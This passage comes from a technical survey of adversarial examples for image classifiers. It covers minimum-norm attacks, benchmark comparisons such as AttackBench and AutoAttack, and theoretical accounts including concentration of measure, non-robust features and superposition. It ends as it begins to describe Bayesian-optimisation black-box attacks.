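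FAB also handles pixel limits better than DeepFool. If the first input of the four-input classifier can fall by only 0.1, DeepFool projects as usual and then clips the change of −0.145 to −0.1, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of the required 0.4. FAB's projection makes up the difference with the other inputs and gives (−0.1, 0.133, −0.067, 0.067), which reaches the boundary exactly.

Rescaling the scores or adding a constant to all of them does not change FAB's result, so FAB avoids the kind of masking that distillation causes.

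### Adjusting the budget during the attack

DDN works only in ℓ2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to all four norms with an attack called FMN. Each step moves along the gradient of the margin and then projects the perturbation back within a budget ε that changes as the attack proceeds. Until the first success, the budget is

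ε = ‖δ‖ + margin ÷ (dual norm of the margin's gradient),

which is a linear estimate of where the boundary lies. On the four-input classifier, this gives the exact ℓ2 distance of 0.171 straight away, whereas DDN needs dozens of steps to get there. After the first success, ε shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ whenever the current image has a wrong label and grows by 1 + γ whenever it doesn't. Whenever ε shrinks, the attack also limits it to the size of the best perturbation found so far. Since γ itself decreases over time, the swings across the boundary die down.

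DDN rescales every perturbation to length ε, while FMN shortens only those longer than ε. Pintor and colleagues argue that forced rescaling hampers the search in norms other than L2, particularly those that favour changing only a few entries.

Other attacks keep the penalty but adjust its weight as they go. ALMA uses an augmented Lagrangian method that raises the weight on misclassification while the model's label is still correct and lowers it once the attack has succeeded, so it needs no separate search for c. Primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD) also alternates between updating the perturbation and the weight. Its proximal step handles the norm directly, which helps with norms that have no useful gradient. For ℓ0, this step sets small entries of the perturbation to zero.

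The ℓ0 norm is hardest for gradient methods because a small adjustment to an entry that has already changed doesn't affect the count. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with the smooth sum

δ₁²/(δ₁² + σ) + δ₂²/(δ₂² + σ) + …, with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.3 contributes 0.99 to the sum, a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09, and a change of 0.001 contributes 0.001. The attack lowers this sum, divided by the number of entries, together with a loss that is zero only when the label is wrong. Gradient steps still leave many tiny changes, so after each step the attack sets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3 and is adjusted slightly, up after a success to remove more changes and down after a failure.

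### Scoring an attack

A single success rate says little about a minimum-norm attack because it depends on the budget. AttackBench, introduced earlier as a source of DeepFool's scores, uses the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. A stronger attack lowers the curve and reduces the area beneath it. To compare attacks, Cinà and colleagues first take the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. Let ε₀ be the budget at which this combined result brings accuracy to zero. An attack's optimality is then

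(clean accuracy × ε₀ − area for this attack) ÷ (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area for the combined result),

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀.

Of the five images in the earlier example, one is misclassified from the start, so its distance is 0, and the other four have smallest perturbations of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.12. The combined area is the average of the five distances, 0.04. Clean accuracy is 0.8 and ε₀ is 0.12, so the first term is 0.096. A weaker attack might find perturbations of 0.01, 0.03, 0.08 and 0.2. The last counts as 0.12 because the curve stops there, so the area is 0.048 and the optimality is (0.096 − 0.048) ÷ (0.096 − 0.04), or 86%. That score is high for an attack whose area is 20% too large even after the cut-off hides part of its worst result.

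Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. They allowed 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and kept the best adversarial example found, whereas many programs return only the last one. The table lists average optimality. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and "targeted" means the attack tries several wrong classes in turn.

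| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | FMN, 85.3 | σ-zero, 99.8 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | APGD, 90.9 | APGD, 98.0 |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9 | APGD, 92.9 | DDN, at least 98.1 |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6 | APGD, 97.5 | Targeted APGD, 99.2 |

APGD does well although it was designed for fixed budgets. It is slower, however, because AttackBench has to search for the smallest budget at which it succeeds on each image. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, APGD took 709 seconds and DDN took 278.

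Nearly all the top attacks normalise or project the gradient, so that its size doesn't determine the step, and none of the first-placed attacks uses a fixed step size. The ℓ∞ Carlini–Wagner attack came near the bottom with 62.5, but the researchers had to run it for fewer than its usual 10,000 steps per weight to stay within the limit on passes.

An attack's implementation can matter more than the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ1, APGD scored 90.9 with its original code and about 26 in the ART library. ART starts from five random points instead of one, which used up the passes before the search reached small budgets. But on ImageNet in ℓ2, the original code scored 36.2 with the cross-entropy loss, while another library's version scored 95.9 with a loss based on score differences. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, therefore advise testers to check an attack's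 code before relying on its results.

### AutoAttack and ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

No attack in AttackBench reached 100, so a combination should find smaller perturbations than any single attack. The standard combination is AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses for its rankings. It runs four attacks in sequence at one fixed budget: APGD with the cross-entropy loss, APGD with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the network's output scores, FAB, and the black-box Square attack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

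Scionis and colleagues built ensembles that estimate the whole curve instead. Their pool has seven attacks: σ-zero, FMN, PDPGD, PDGD (PDPGD without the proximal step), ALMA, DDN, and a version of APGD that adjusts its budget as FMN does. DeepFool and FAB aren't in the pool. Most of the seven can restart from five random points, and all can target each of the nine most likely wrong classes.

A greedy procedure divides a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image among the attacks. At each stage it adds the passes that increase optimality most per extra pass. For example, it would give one attack 200 more passes for a gain of 0.4 points rather than give another 1,000 more for a gain of 1 point. The larger ensembles contain the smaller ones, so a tester can start with 4,000 passes and continue later. In ℓ∞, the smallest ensemble gives 800 passes to FMN and 3,200 to the modified APGD.

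The researchers used 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. They chose the ensembles on 17 networks and compared them with AutoAttack on the other 13. The first three results columns count the networks on which an ensemble's optimality was at least as high as AutoAttack's. The last two columns compare robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual budget, using 12,000 passes.

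| Norm | 4,000 passes | 8,000 passes | 12,000 passes | Accuracy no higher than AutoAttack's | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack remains slightly stronger in ℓ∞ at its usual budget, but it overstates robustness in ℓ2. On one ImageNet network, accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the largest ensemble.

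The comparison of curves is uneven. AutoAttack tests a single budget, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve bends upwards, those lines lie above it and lower AutoAttack's score. The largest ensemble also always used more passes than AutoAttack, which used between 192 and 7,006 per image on the 13 networks, depending on how robust they were.

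### Rankings change with the budget

Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack at different ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. All ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places in ℓ∞.

One way to compare networks without choosing a budget is to divide the area under each network's curve by the area for an imaginary best defence, whose distance on each image is the largest that any of the networks achieved. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 network leads another by 70.3% to 58.9%. Their curves cross at a larger budget, and over the whole range the second network scores slightly higher, 60.4 against 59.5.

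The choice of norm matters even more. The CIFAR-10 network that ranks first in ℓ∞ comes 13th in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2.

The next table gives the highest robust accuracy among the 30 networks at the standard budgets. Each network's robust accuracy is the lower of its results against AutoAttack and against the largest ensemble.

| Images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.8% at 8/255 | 77.1% at 0.5 | 51.7% at 12 |
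| ImageNet | 53.9% at 4/255 | 31.3% at 3 | 40.7% at 40 |

These figures are from July 2026, but the pool doesn't include the strongest networks. The RobustBench leader for CIFAR-10 had 73.71% robust accuracy in April, and ConvNeXt-L has 60.1% on ImageNet, both under ℓ∞ attacks at the same budgets. With only 1,000 images, chance can shift a result by about three points either way. No single network achieves all the figures in any one row. The two networks that share first place on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞ keep only about 10% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks.

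### Detecting a missed minimum

A tester doesn't always need a better attack to tell that an attack has missed adversarial examples. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran three ℓ1 attacks with an added limit on the change to each colour value. Every perturbation that meets this limit is also allowed without it, so an attack that does better with the limit must have missed adversarial examples without it.

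With an ℓ1 budget of 20, APGD fooled a vision transformer for ImageNet on 63.50% of images. Its success rate rose to 67.25% with the added limit that no colour value could change by more than 4/255. Without that limit, APGD had therefore missed adversarial examples within its budget, which Shirian and colleagues attribute to limited computation. FMN without the added limit succeeded on 76.00% of images, so APGD's 63.50% was at least 12.5 percentage points below the highest possible rate.

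Agreement between attacks is weaker evidence that they come close to the minimum. In ℓ∞, increasing the passes from 4,000 to 12,000 raised the ensembles' average optimality on the 13 networks by only 0.28 points, which suggests that running the same attacks for longer would improve the results little. But optimality measures distance from the best result in the pool, and every attack in the pool uses gradients. Scionis and colleagues accept that the pool can't properly assess defences that obscure their gradients.

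### Lower bounds from exact verification

Only a proof can show that no closer adversarial example exists. For a network with rectifiers, such a proof can check every combination of rectifiers being on or off, because the scores are linear in the input within each combination.

The earlier one-input score, 0.4 − 10δ + 20·max(0, δ − 0.05), has one rectifier, which gives two cases for positive δ. When the rectifier is off, the score reaches zero at δ = 0.04. When it is on, δ is at least 0.05, so any zero there is larger than 0.04. The smallest positive change that reaches the boundary is therefore exactly 0.04.

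With 100 rectifiers, there can be about 10³⁰ combinations of on and off states. To avoid checking them one by one, verification programs write the problem as a mixed-integer program, in which each rectifier has a variable that is 0 or 1. The solver temporarily lets these variables take values in between. This relaxed problem allows everything the real network can do and more, so its smallest perturbation can't be larger than the true minimum. This gives a lower bound, which remains valid if the solver stops early. When the lower bound equals the distance that an attack found, that distance is the exact minimum.

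Croce and Hein point out that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard and takes too much computation for large, normally trained networks. For the networks in the RobustBench rankings, attacks alone therefore give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If a network keeps 67.8% accuracy under attack, at least 32.2% of the images are misclassified or have an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation size, but without a proof the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 67.8%.

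Guarantees that take less computation, such as those based on the Lipschitz constant, can be applied to larger networks but are much looser. On the small convolutional network that Tsuzuku and colleagues studied, DeepFool's perturbation was about 80 times as long as the guaranteed distance. Even if a stronger attack found perturbations a third as long, they would still be more than 25 times the guaranteed distance.

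## High-dimensional geometry and learned features as explanations

Minimum-norm attacks measure how close an image is to the decision boundary, but they don't explain why it is so close. Linear behaviour and tilted boundaries are two possible reasons. Other explanations are based on the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, or on what networks learn from their training data.

### Why random noise has to be so much longer

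In the MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, random noise caused no errors even when it was longer than the calculated perturbations. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that if the decision boundary is nearly flat, random noise typically has to be about √d times as long as the smallest perturbation that changes the classification, where d is the number of input entries.

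The derivation is short for a perfectly flat boundary at distance r from the image. A step of length t in a random direction moves the image towards the boundary by only t·cos θ, where θ is the angle between the step and the shortest path. Crossing the boundary therefore takes a step of length

t = r ÷ |cos θ|,

forwards or backwards. The number cos θ is one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so cos²θ is 1/d on average. A typical |cos θ| is then about 1/√d, and t is about √d·r.

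For an ImageNet input with 150,528 entries, √d is 388, but individual directions vary widely around this figure. Half need a step more than 575 times as long as the best perturbation, and one in 20 needs a step less than 198 times as long.

Noise of length √d·r spread over d colour values changes them by a root mean square of r, which is the entire length of the best perturbation. DeepFool's median perturbation for a standard ResNet-50 had a length of 0.31, so the equivalent noise changes a typical colour value by 0.31, or 79 of the 255 levels, which anyone would see.

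Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attack that picks m random directions and finds the smallest perturbation combining them that changes the network's label. This perturbation must be about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest one possible in any direction, where d is the number of input dimensions. When m is 1% of d, the factor is only 10, and tests of four networks on 1,000 images each gave average factors of 10.4 to 11.0. In one demonstration, they built a perturbation from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" that were too faint to see, and the network labelled the perturbed image a pineapple.

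The proof for curved boundaries holds only if the curvature is very small. At every point of the boundary between two classes, a ball with a radius of at least 5d/m times the distance r must fit against the boundary on each side without crossing it. For a single random direction and r = 0.31, the radius must exceed 230,000, in a space where the two most distant images are 388 apart. Fawzi and colleagues take the good match in their experiments as evidence that real boundaries have little curvature. Their curvature estimates from two-dimensional slices were also low enough for the theorem to apply with m equal to a thousandth of d, though a slice can miss curvature in other directions.

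The error rate on noisy copies of an image can also be used to estimate the image's distance from the decision boundary. Near a flat boundary, noise with a root mean square of 0.1 moves the image towards the boundary by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, whatever the number of dimensions. If the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations away, at a distance of 0.23. If the boundary were at a distance of 3, the network would misclassify fewer than one copy in 10¹⁹⁰. A network can therefore classify almost all noisy copies of an image correctly and still have adversarial examples very close to that image.

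None of this explains why r is small. The √d rule relates two distances, and it would also hold for a network whose boundaries were all far from the images.

### Most images lie near the edge of their class

Concentration of measure is one proposed explanation for the short distance between an input and its adversarial example. In a high-dimensional space, nearly all the volume of a large region can lie close to its edge.

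For example, a simple classifier might add up all the colour values of an image and choose its label according to whether the total is below or above half the maximum. If each of the 150,528 values is either 0 or 1, the number of ones across all possible images averages 75,264, with a standard deviation of 194. About two thirds of these images would therefore get the other label if at most 194 values, or 0.13% of the total, were changed.

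Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved that every classifier has this weakness. Their theorem concerns all possible images of n × n pixels with h colour channels, and any class that contains at most half of them. Only one class can be larger than that. For any share s between 0 and 1, fewer than a share s of the images in the class keep their label under every change of up to

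2 + n·√((h/2)·ln(2/s))

colour values. For 224 × 224 pixels, three colours and s = 1%, this comes to 633 values. More than 99% of the images in the class are thus within 633 changed values, 0.42% of the total, of another class.

The proof treats each image as a point in a network and joins two points if their images differ in one colour value. A known theorem about such networks shows that a small group of points must grow enormously when every point within 633 steps is added to it. If 1% of a class were safe from all changes to up to 633 colour values, this growth would produce a group larger than the class but still inside it, which is impossible. The classifier that adds up colour values shows that no general theorem could give a bound that grows more slowly with image size.

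The theorem is less useful in other norms. For ordinary 8-bit images of this size, a second version gives a Euclidean bound of 6.3, about 20 times DeepFool's median distance for ResNet-50, so real networks could be far more robust than they are without contradicting the theorem. In ℓ∞ the theorem gives no useful limit, because the bound approaches the full range of a colour value.

Other theorems assume a particular distribution of data. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) placed two classes on concentric spheres. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes this as the first attempt to explain adversarial examples with high-dimensional geometry. Errors on a sphere are farthest from the other points when they form a single round cap. In d dimensions, the edge of a cap that covers 0.1% of the surface is only 3.1/√d of the radius from the equator, and most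 of the surface is very near the equator. If a classifier has an error rate of 0.1% in 150,528 dimensions, the distance from a typical point to the nearest error is therefore at most about 1% of the radius. Shafahi and colleagues likewise argue in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) that, for certain distributions, every decision boundary passes close to a large share of the inputs.

### Do these theorems apply to photographs?

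Natural images fill very little of the space of possible images, and people classify them reliably despite small changes. Dai and Gifford's theorem, however, gives every possible image equal weight. A class such as "cat" contains every cat photograph and all its noisy versions, and the barely recognisable versions vastly outnumber the clear ones. The theorem shows that most members of this class are near its edge, but the clear photographs could all be in the remaining 1%.

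Dai and Gifford reply that human vision obeys the same limit. They imagine a person who either labels each image or leaves it unlabelled. If the person leaves at least half of all images unlabelled because they look like static, the theorem applies to the class of labelled images, so a small change can turn most of them into images the person would not label. Small changes can also add meaning. Drawing the outline of a parachute on static alters few pixels, yet people see a parachute. People and networks are therefore sensitive to different small changes.

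This reply answers the claim that human vision is an exception to the theorem, but it leaves the theorem explaining much less. An adversarial example is a change that people don't notice, and the theorem can't predict which small changes people will miss. Dai and Gifford also accept that line drawings can be large in Euclidean length, so the example doesn't cover the Euclidean norm.

Whether theorems about data distributions apply to real images depends on how concentrated those images are. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* reports that researchers have estimated this concentration for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and that others have proved adversarial examples avoidable when each class occupies a sufficiently small region. The success of adversarial training is also evidence against an insurmountable barrier to robustness at the usual perturbation budgets.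 The strongest CIFAR-10 networks keep most of their accuracy under attack, while an ordinary network with the same 3,072 inputs keeps none.

A newer geometric account looks at the network's classes instead of the data. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examines the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, such as "cat". This set has about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and about 135,000 out of 150,528 for ImageNet. The network's classes therefore extend in nearly every direction, though natural images may fill little of the space. Most inputs in these classes are meaningless to people.

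The effect of dimension is easier to see with a flat set. In d-dimensional space, the distance from a random point to a k-dimensional flat set through the origin is typically √((d − k)/d) times the point's distance from the origin. With d = 3,072, this ratio is 1/16 when k = 3,060 and 99.5% when k = 30. The network's sets aren't flat, so this is only an analogy, but it shows how every image could be close to every class. If the account is right, networks with lower-dimensional classes should be more robust. The account doesn't by itself explain why training produces such large classes.

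### Networks with random weights

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the earlier theorems about fully connected networks with random weights to convolutional networks, the usual type for images. They proved that, for any fixed input with entries between −1 and 1, a single gradient step changes the predicted class with a probability of at least 95% over the choice of weights. The step's Euclidean length stays below a constant regardless of d, the number of entries in the input. If most entries are well away from zero, the input's length grows like √d, so the step's length relative to the input's shrinks like 1/√d.

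The proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The score of the two-class network is at most some constant a in absolute value.
2. The gradient of the score has a length of at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

Together they imply that the gradient has length at least 2C/3 throughout this neighbourhood. Following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the score by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the score changes sign. A more technical version of the argument covers a single straight step.

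The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, no pooling layers, a sufficiently large image and standard random starting weights. The number of channels, the separate maps that each layer computes, must not grow much from one layer to the next, but image classifiers usually expand three colour channels into dozens at the start. The number of channels must also be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of image positions. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes the rectifier, though Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar proof to work for it.

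A random network's labels mean nothing, so changing one isn't an error in the usual sense. The table therefore compares distances, listing 1/√d beside the average relative perturbations that DeepFool needed on trained networks in its original tests.

| Images | 1/√d | DeepFool, relative Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.6% | 11% and 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.8% | 2.3% and 3.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.26% | 0.19% and 0.27% |

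For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the two distances are surprisingly close. Ordinary training may therefore barely move the boundary from where random weights would put it. The match could also be a coincidence, since the theorem doesn't specify its constant and DeepFool overestimates the distance. Training can certainly change the distance. For CIFAR-10, an image's length divided by √d is about 0.5, and the best network that Scionis and colleagues tested kept 77.1% accuracy under perturbations of that length.

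### Patterns that people don't notice

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples come from patterns in the data that predict the label, whereas the explanations so far attribute them to a flaw in the classifier or a property of the space. For example, if every cat picture contained a faint pattern of changes of one colour level and every dog picture contained its negative, a classifier could use the pattern to label every picture correctly, even though people couldn't see it. An attacker could then change the classifier's label from "cat" to "dog" by changing each colour value by two levels.

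They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1:

- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is greater than zero.
- It is robustly useful if the average is still greater than zero after an attacker changes each image, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as small as possible.
- A useful feature that fails the second test is a useful non-robust feature.

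Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, robust or not. In an example with two inputs, the first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of only 0.001. The most accurate classifier gives the second input 100 times the weight of the first and is right 99.95% of the time, but the mean of each class is only 0.11 from the decision boundary. A classifier that uses only the first input is right 84% of the time, but the mean of each class is 1 from the boundary.

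This boundary is tilted towards a direction in which the data varies little, as Tanay and Griffin described. Here, though, the tilt greatly improves accuracy on new data and doesn't result from overfitting. In the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training makes the classifier behave as if every direction had extra variance, which reduces the weight on the second input.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

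To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new classifier on nothing but adversarial examples with wrong labels:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or as the next class on the list.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD towards that class. The Euclidean budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.
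4. Label the altered image with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

A picture from step 4 looks to a person like a dog with the label "frog". The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
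| Altered towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%. The last row gives the strongest evidence because every dog is labelled "frog", so a network that relies on visible shapes should call every unaltered dog a frog and score close to zero. The new network instead labelled 43.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also applied to ordinary pictures.

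A second experiment removed non-robust features from the CIFAR-10 training images. For each image, the researchers started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same output for both. They then trained a new network on the adjusted images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network in place of the adversarially trained one.

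| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on images from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on images from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the training images gave the network some robustness, though much less than adversarial training did. Similar results with other architectures make it unlikely that the images merely encoded the first network's weights.

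Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data would learn the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images altered towards the next class. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the relabelling experiment on medical images and also finds that non-robust features alone give better-than-chance accuracy.

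### Objections to the feature explanation

Gabriel Goh (2019) pointed out that a perturbation towards "frog" may also add a little of what people recognise as a frog. A network trained on the randomly relabelled images could then learn from these robust features. Goh measured this leakage and found that it contributed a small amount of test accuracy. Leakage can't easily explain the result of the other version of the experiment, in which the robust features point to the wrong class.

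Preetum Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks. A new network trained on them can't learn to classify ordinary images. These examples fit the older view of adversarial examples as accidents of one network. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that non-robust features are one sufficient cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also distinguishes examples that exploit non-robust features from those that don't, and calls the second kind "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of weights.

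*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tests whether a network can learn good general-purpose representations from non-robust features alone. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), it found that these features help only when the network trains on labels. This limits how far they can be considered real properties of the pictured objects, but they can still explain adversarial examples in ordinary classifiers, which train on labels. *Natural Jammers* also identifies a set of unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes this to non-robust features that point to the wrong class.

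Menn and colleagues dispute that the patterns are meaningless to people. People could usually name the object in a perturbation averaged over many networks. VGG-16, which was not one of those networks, picked the original class out of 20 for 56% of the averaged perturbations, compared with 5.5% for perturbations from a single network and 5% for guessing. Part of what looks like noise in a single perturbation may therefore be a recognisable pattern mostly hidden by real noise. This conflicts with the description of the features as incomprehensible, but not with the result that networks can learn from them.

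### More features than dimensions

More recent explanations focus on how networks store features. A layer with 512 units can represent thousands of features if each corresponds to a direction and the directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. It works on ordinary images because only a few features are active at once, so the overlaps add little error.

An attacker can make the overlaps add up. Suppose 1,000 other features each overlap with the "frog" feature by 0.05, measured as the dot product of their directions. Changing each of them by 0.02, with the sign chosen to increase the "frog" reading, raises that reading by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1. With random signs, the typical change is only 0.03. The linear explanation uses the same arithmetic, but for pixels instead of features inside the network.

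Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. When the features were rarer in the training data, the networks used more superposition. Their vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for one marked dip where the networks stored features in pairs that point in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, so superposition and robustness affect each other in these networks.

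Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence for a real classifier, ResNet18. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's output from a few features at a time, on copies of the network with different amounts of adversarial training. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust copies, as expected if those copies contain less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet18 to test whether robustness changed as a result.

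Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which they could check the correct label after every perturbation. Each input entry counts as evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A linear network passes this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The best ℓ2 perturbation then follows from the overlaps between the classes' directions, and PGD found nearly the same one, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed at every budget tested, because any change large enough to alter the predicted class also altered the correct one.

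The same task gives an explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes was independent, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlations between pairs of classes raised the rate to 33%. Correlations that linked all the classes made the networks arrange their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

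The results for vision transformers are less clear. The researchers measured how an attack changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target, then compared these changes with those predicted from overlaps in the final layer. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when that layer received only two dimensions, but the network's accuracy on unaltered images was 58.7%. Accuracy rose to 87.4% with five dimensions and 89.3% with ten, while the correlation fell to 0.59 and then 0.16. Strong weight decay, which made the network use fewer dimensions without a forced bottleneck, also raised the correlation. Overlaps in the final layer can therefore explain part of an attack on a reasonably accurate network, but little of it when that layer has as many dimensions as there are classes. Overlaps in earlier layers might explain more, but the main experiments didn't measure them. Stevinson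 and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't necessary for them.

### Which observations each account explains

| Account | Noise fails | One gradient often suffices | Transfer | Adversarial training helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat boundary | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Concentration of measure | Yes | No | No | No |
| Random weights | Yes | Yes | No | No |
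| Non-robust features | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Superposition | Yes | Partly | Yes, if features are arranged alike | Yes |

Concentration theorems prove that an adversarial example exists but give no way to find it. They also apply to each classifier separately, so they don't explain why two networks would fail on the same image. The random-weight theorem doesn't explain this either, because two networks with independent random weights have nearly perpendicular gradients. Non-robust features explain why a perturbation must follow a specific pattern, which noise rarely does, but not why a single gradient is often enough to find that pattern.

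The explanations differ most clearly on whether the data matters. In the experiment with adjusted images, two networks had the same number of inputs and were trained in the ordinary way, yet one kept 21.85% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.5 and the other kept none. Explanations based only on dimension or random weights can't account for that difference. They may still set an upper limit on robustness that current networks have not reached.

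The relabelling experiment conflicts with Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that deep networks have adversarial examples because they overfit. If the perturbations reflected only accidents of one training set, they wouldn't help a new network classify unseen images. Nakkiran's examples show that some perturbations do behave like such accidents, so overfitting could still explain some adversarial examples. The proportion is unknown, because an ordinary attack stops at any perturbation that works, whatever its cause.

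In Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features, a pattern is fragile because of how it appears in the data. Stevinson and colleagues instead explain fragility by superposition, so the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features share its direction. If Stevinson and colleagues are right, giving a network more dimensions for the same data should make it more robust. Von Berg and colleagues did find that wider networks had more distant boundaries on CIFAR-10, up to a point, though they attributed this to the number of parameters.

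The two accounts may also describe successive steps of one process. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. On an artificial dataset whose non-robust features were known, the network dropped exactly those features.

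## Bayesian optimisation attacks

FGSM, DeepFool and their successors need the network's gradient. An attacker who can only submit images and read the class probabilities could estimate the gradient by raising and lowering one colour value at a time. Ru, Cobb and colleagues (2020) point out in *BayesOpt Adversarial Attack* that this takes two queries per value. Inception-v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values, so estimating one gradient would take more than half a million queries. Each query may cost money, and a long run of nearly identical images may expose the attacker.

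Bayesian optimisation is designed to maximise functions that take a lot of time or resources to evaluate. It chooses each query using a statistical model of the results so far.

### The objective

Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, work within a fixed ℓ∞ budget and maximise

f(δ) = log-probability of the most likely wrong class − log-probability of the correct class.

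The altered image is an adversarial example exactly when f(δ) is above zero. The softmax divides the exponential of every class's score by the same total, which cancels in the difference of log-probabilities, so f is the margin with its sign reversed. In the earlier picture of a cat, the scores were 3.1 for "cat" and 2.6 for "dog". An attacker who sees only the probabilities, 0.616 and 0.374, can compute log 0.374 − log 0.616 = −0.5, which equals 2.6 − 3.1. For a targeted attack, the target class replaces the most likely wrong class in f, and the most likely of all the other classes replaces the true class.

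### A Gaussian process as a model of the objective

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any set of points are jointly normal. The kernel k(z, z′) gives the covariance between the values at z and z′. With the kernel exp(−(z − z′)²/2), the correlation falls from 1 at distance 0 to 0.61 at distance 1 and 0.14 at distance 2, so a result at one point helps predict the values at nearby points but is almost irrelevant to distant ones.

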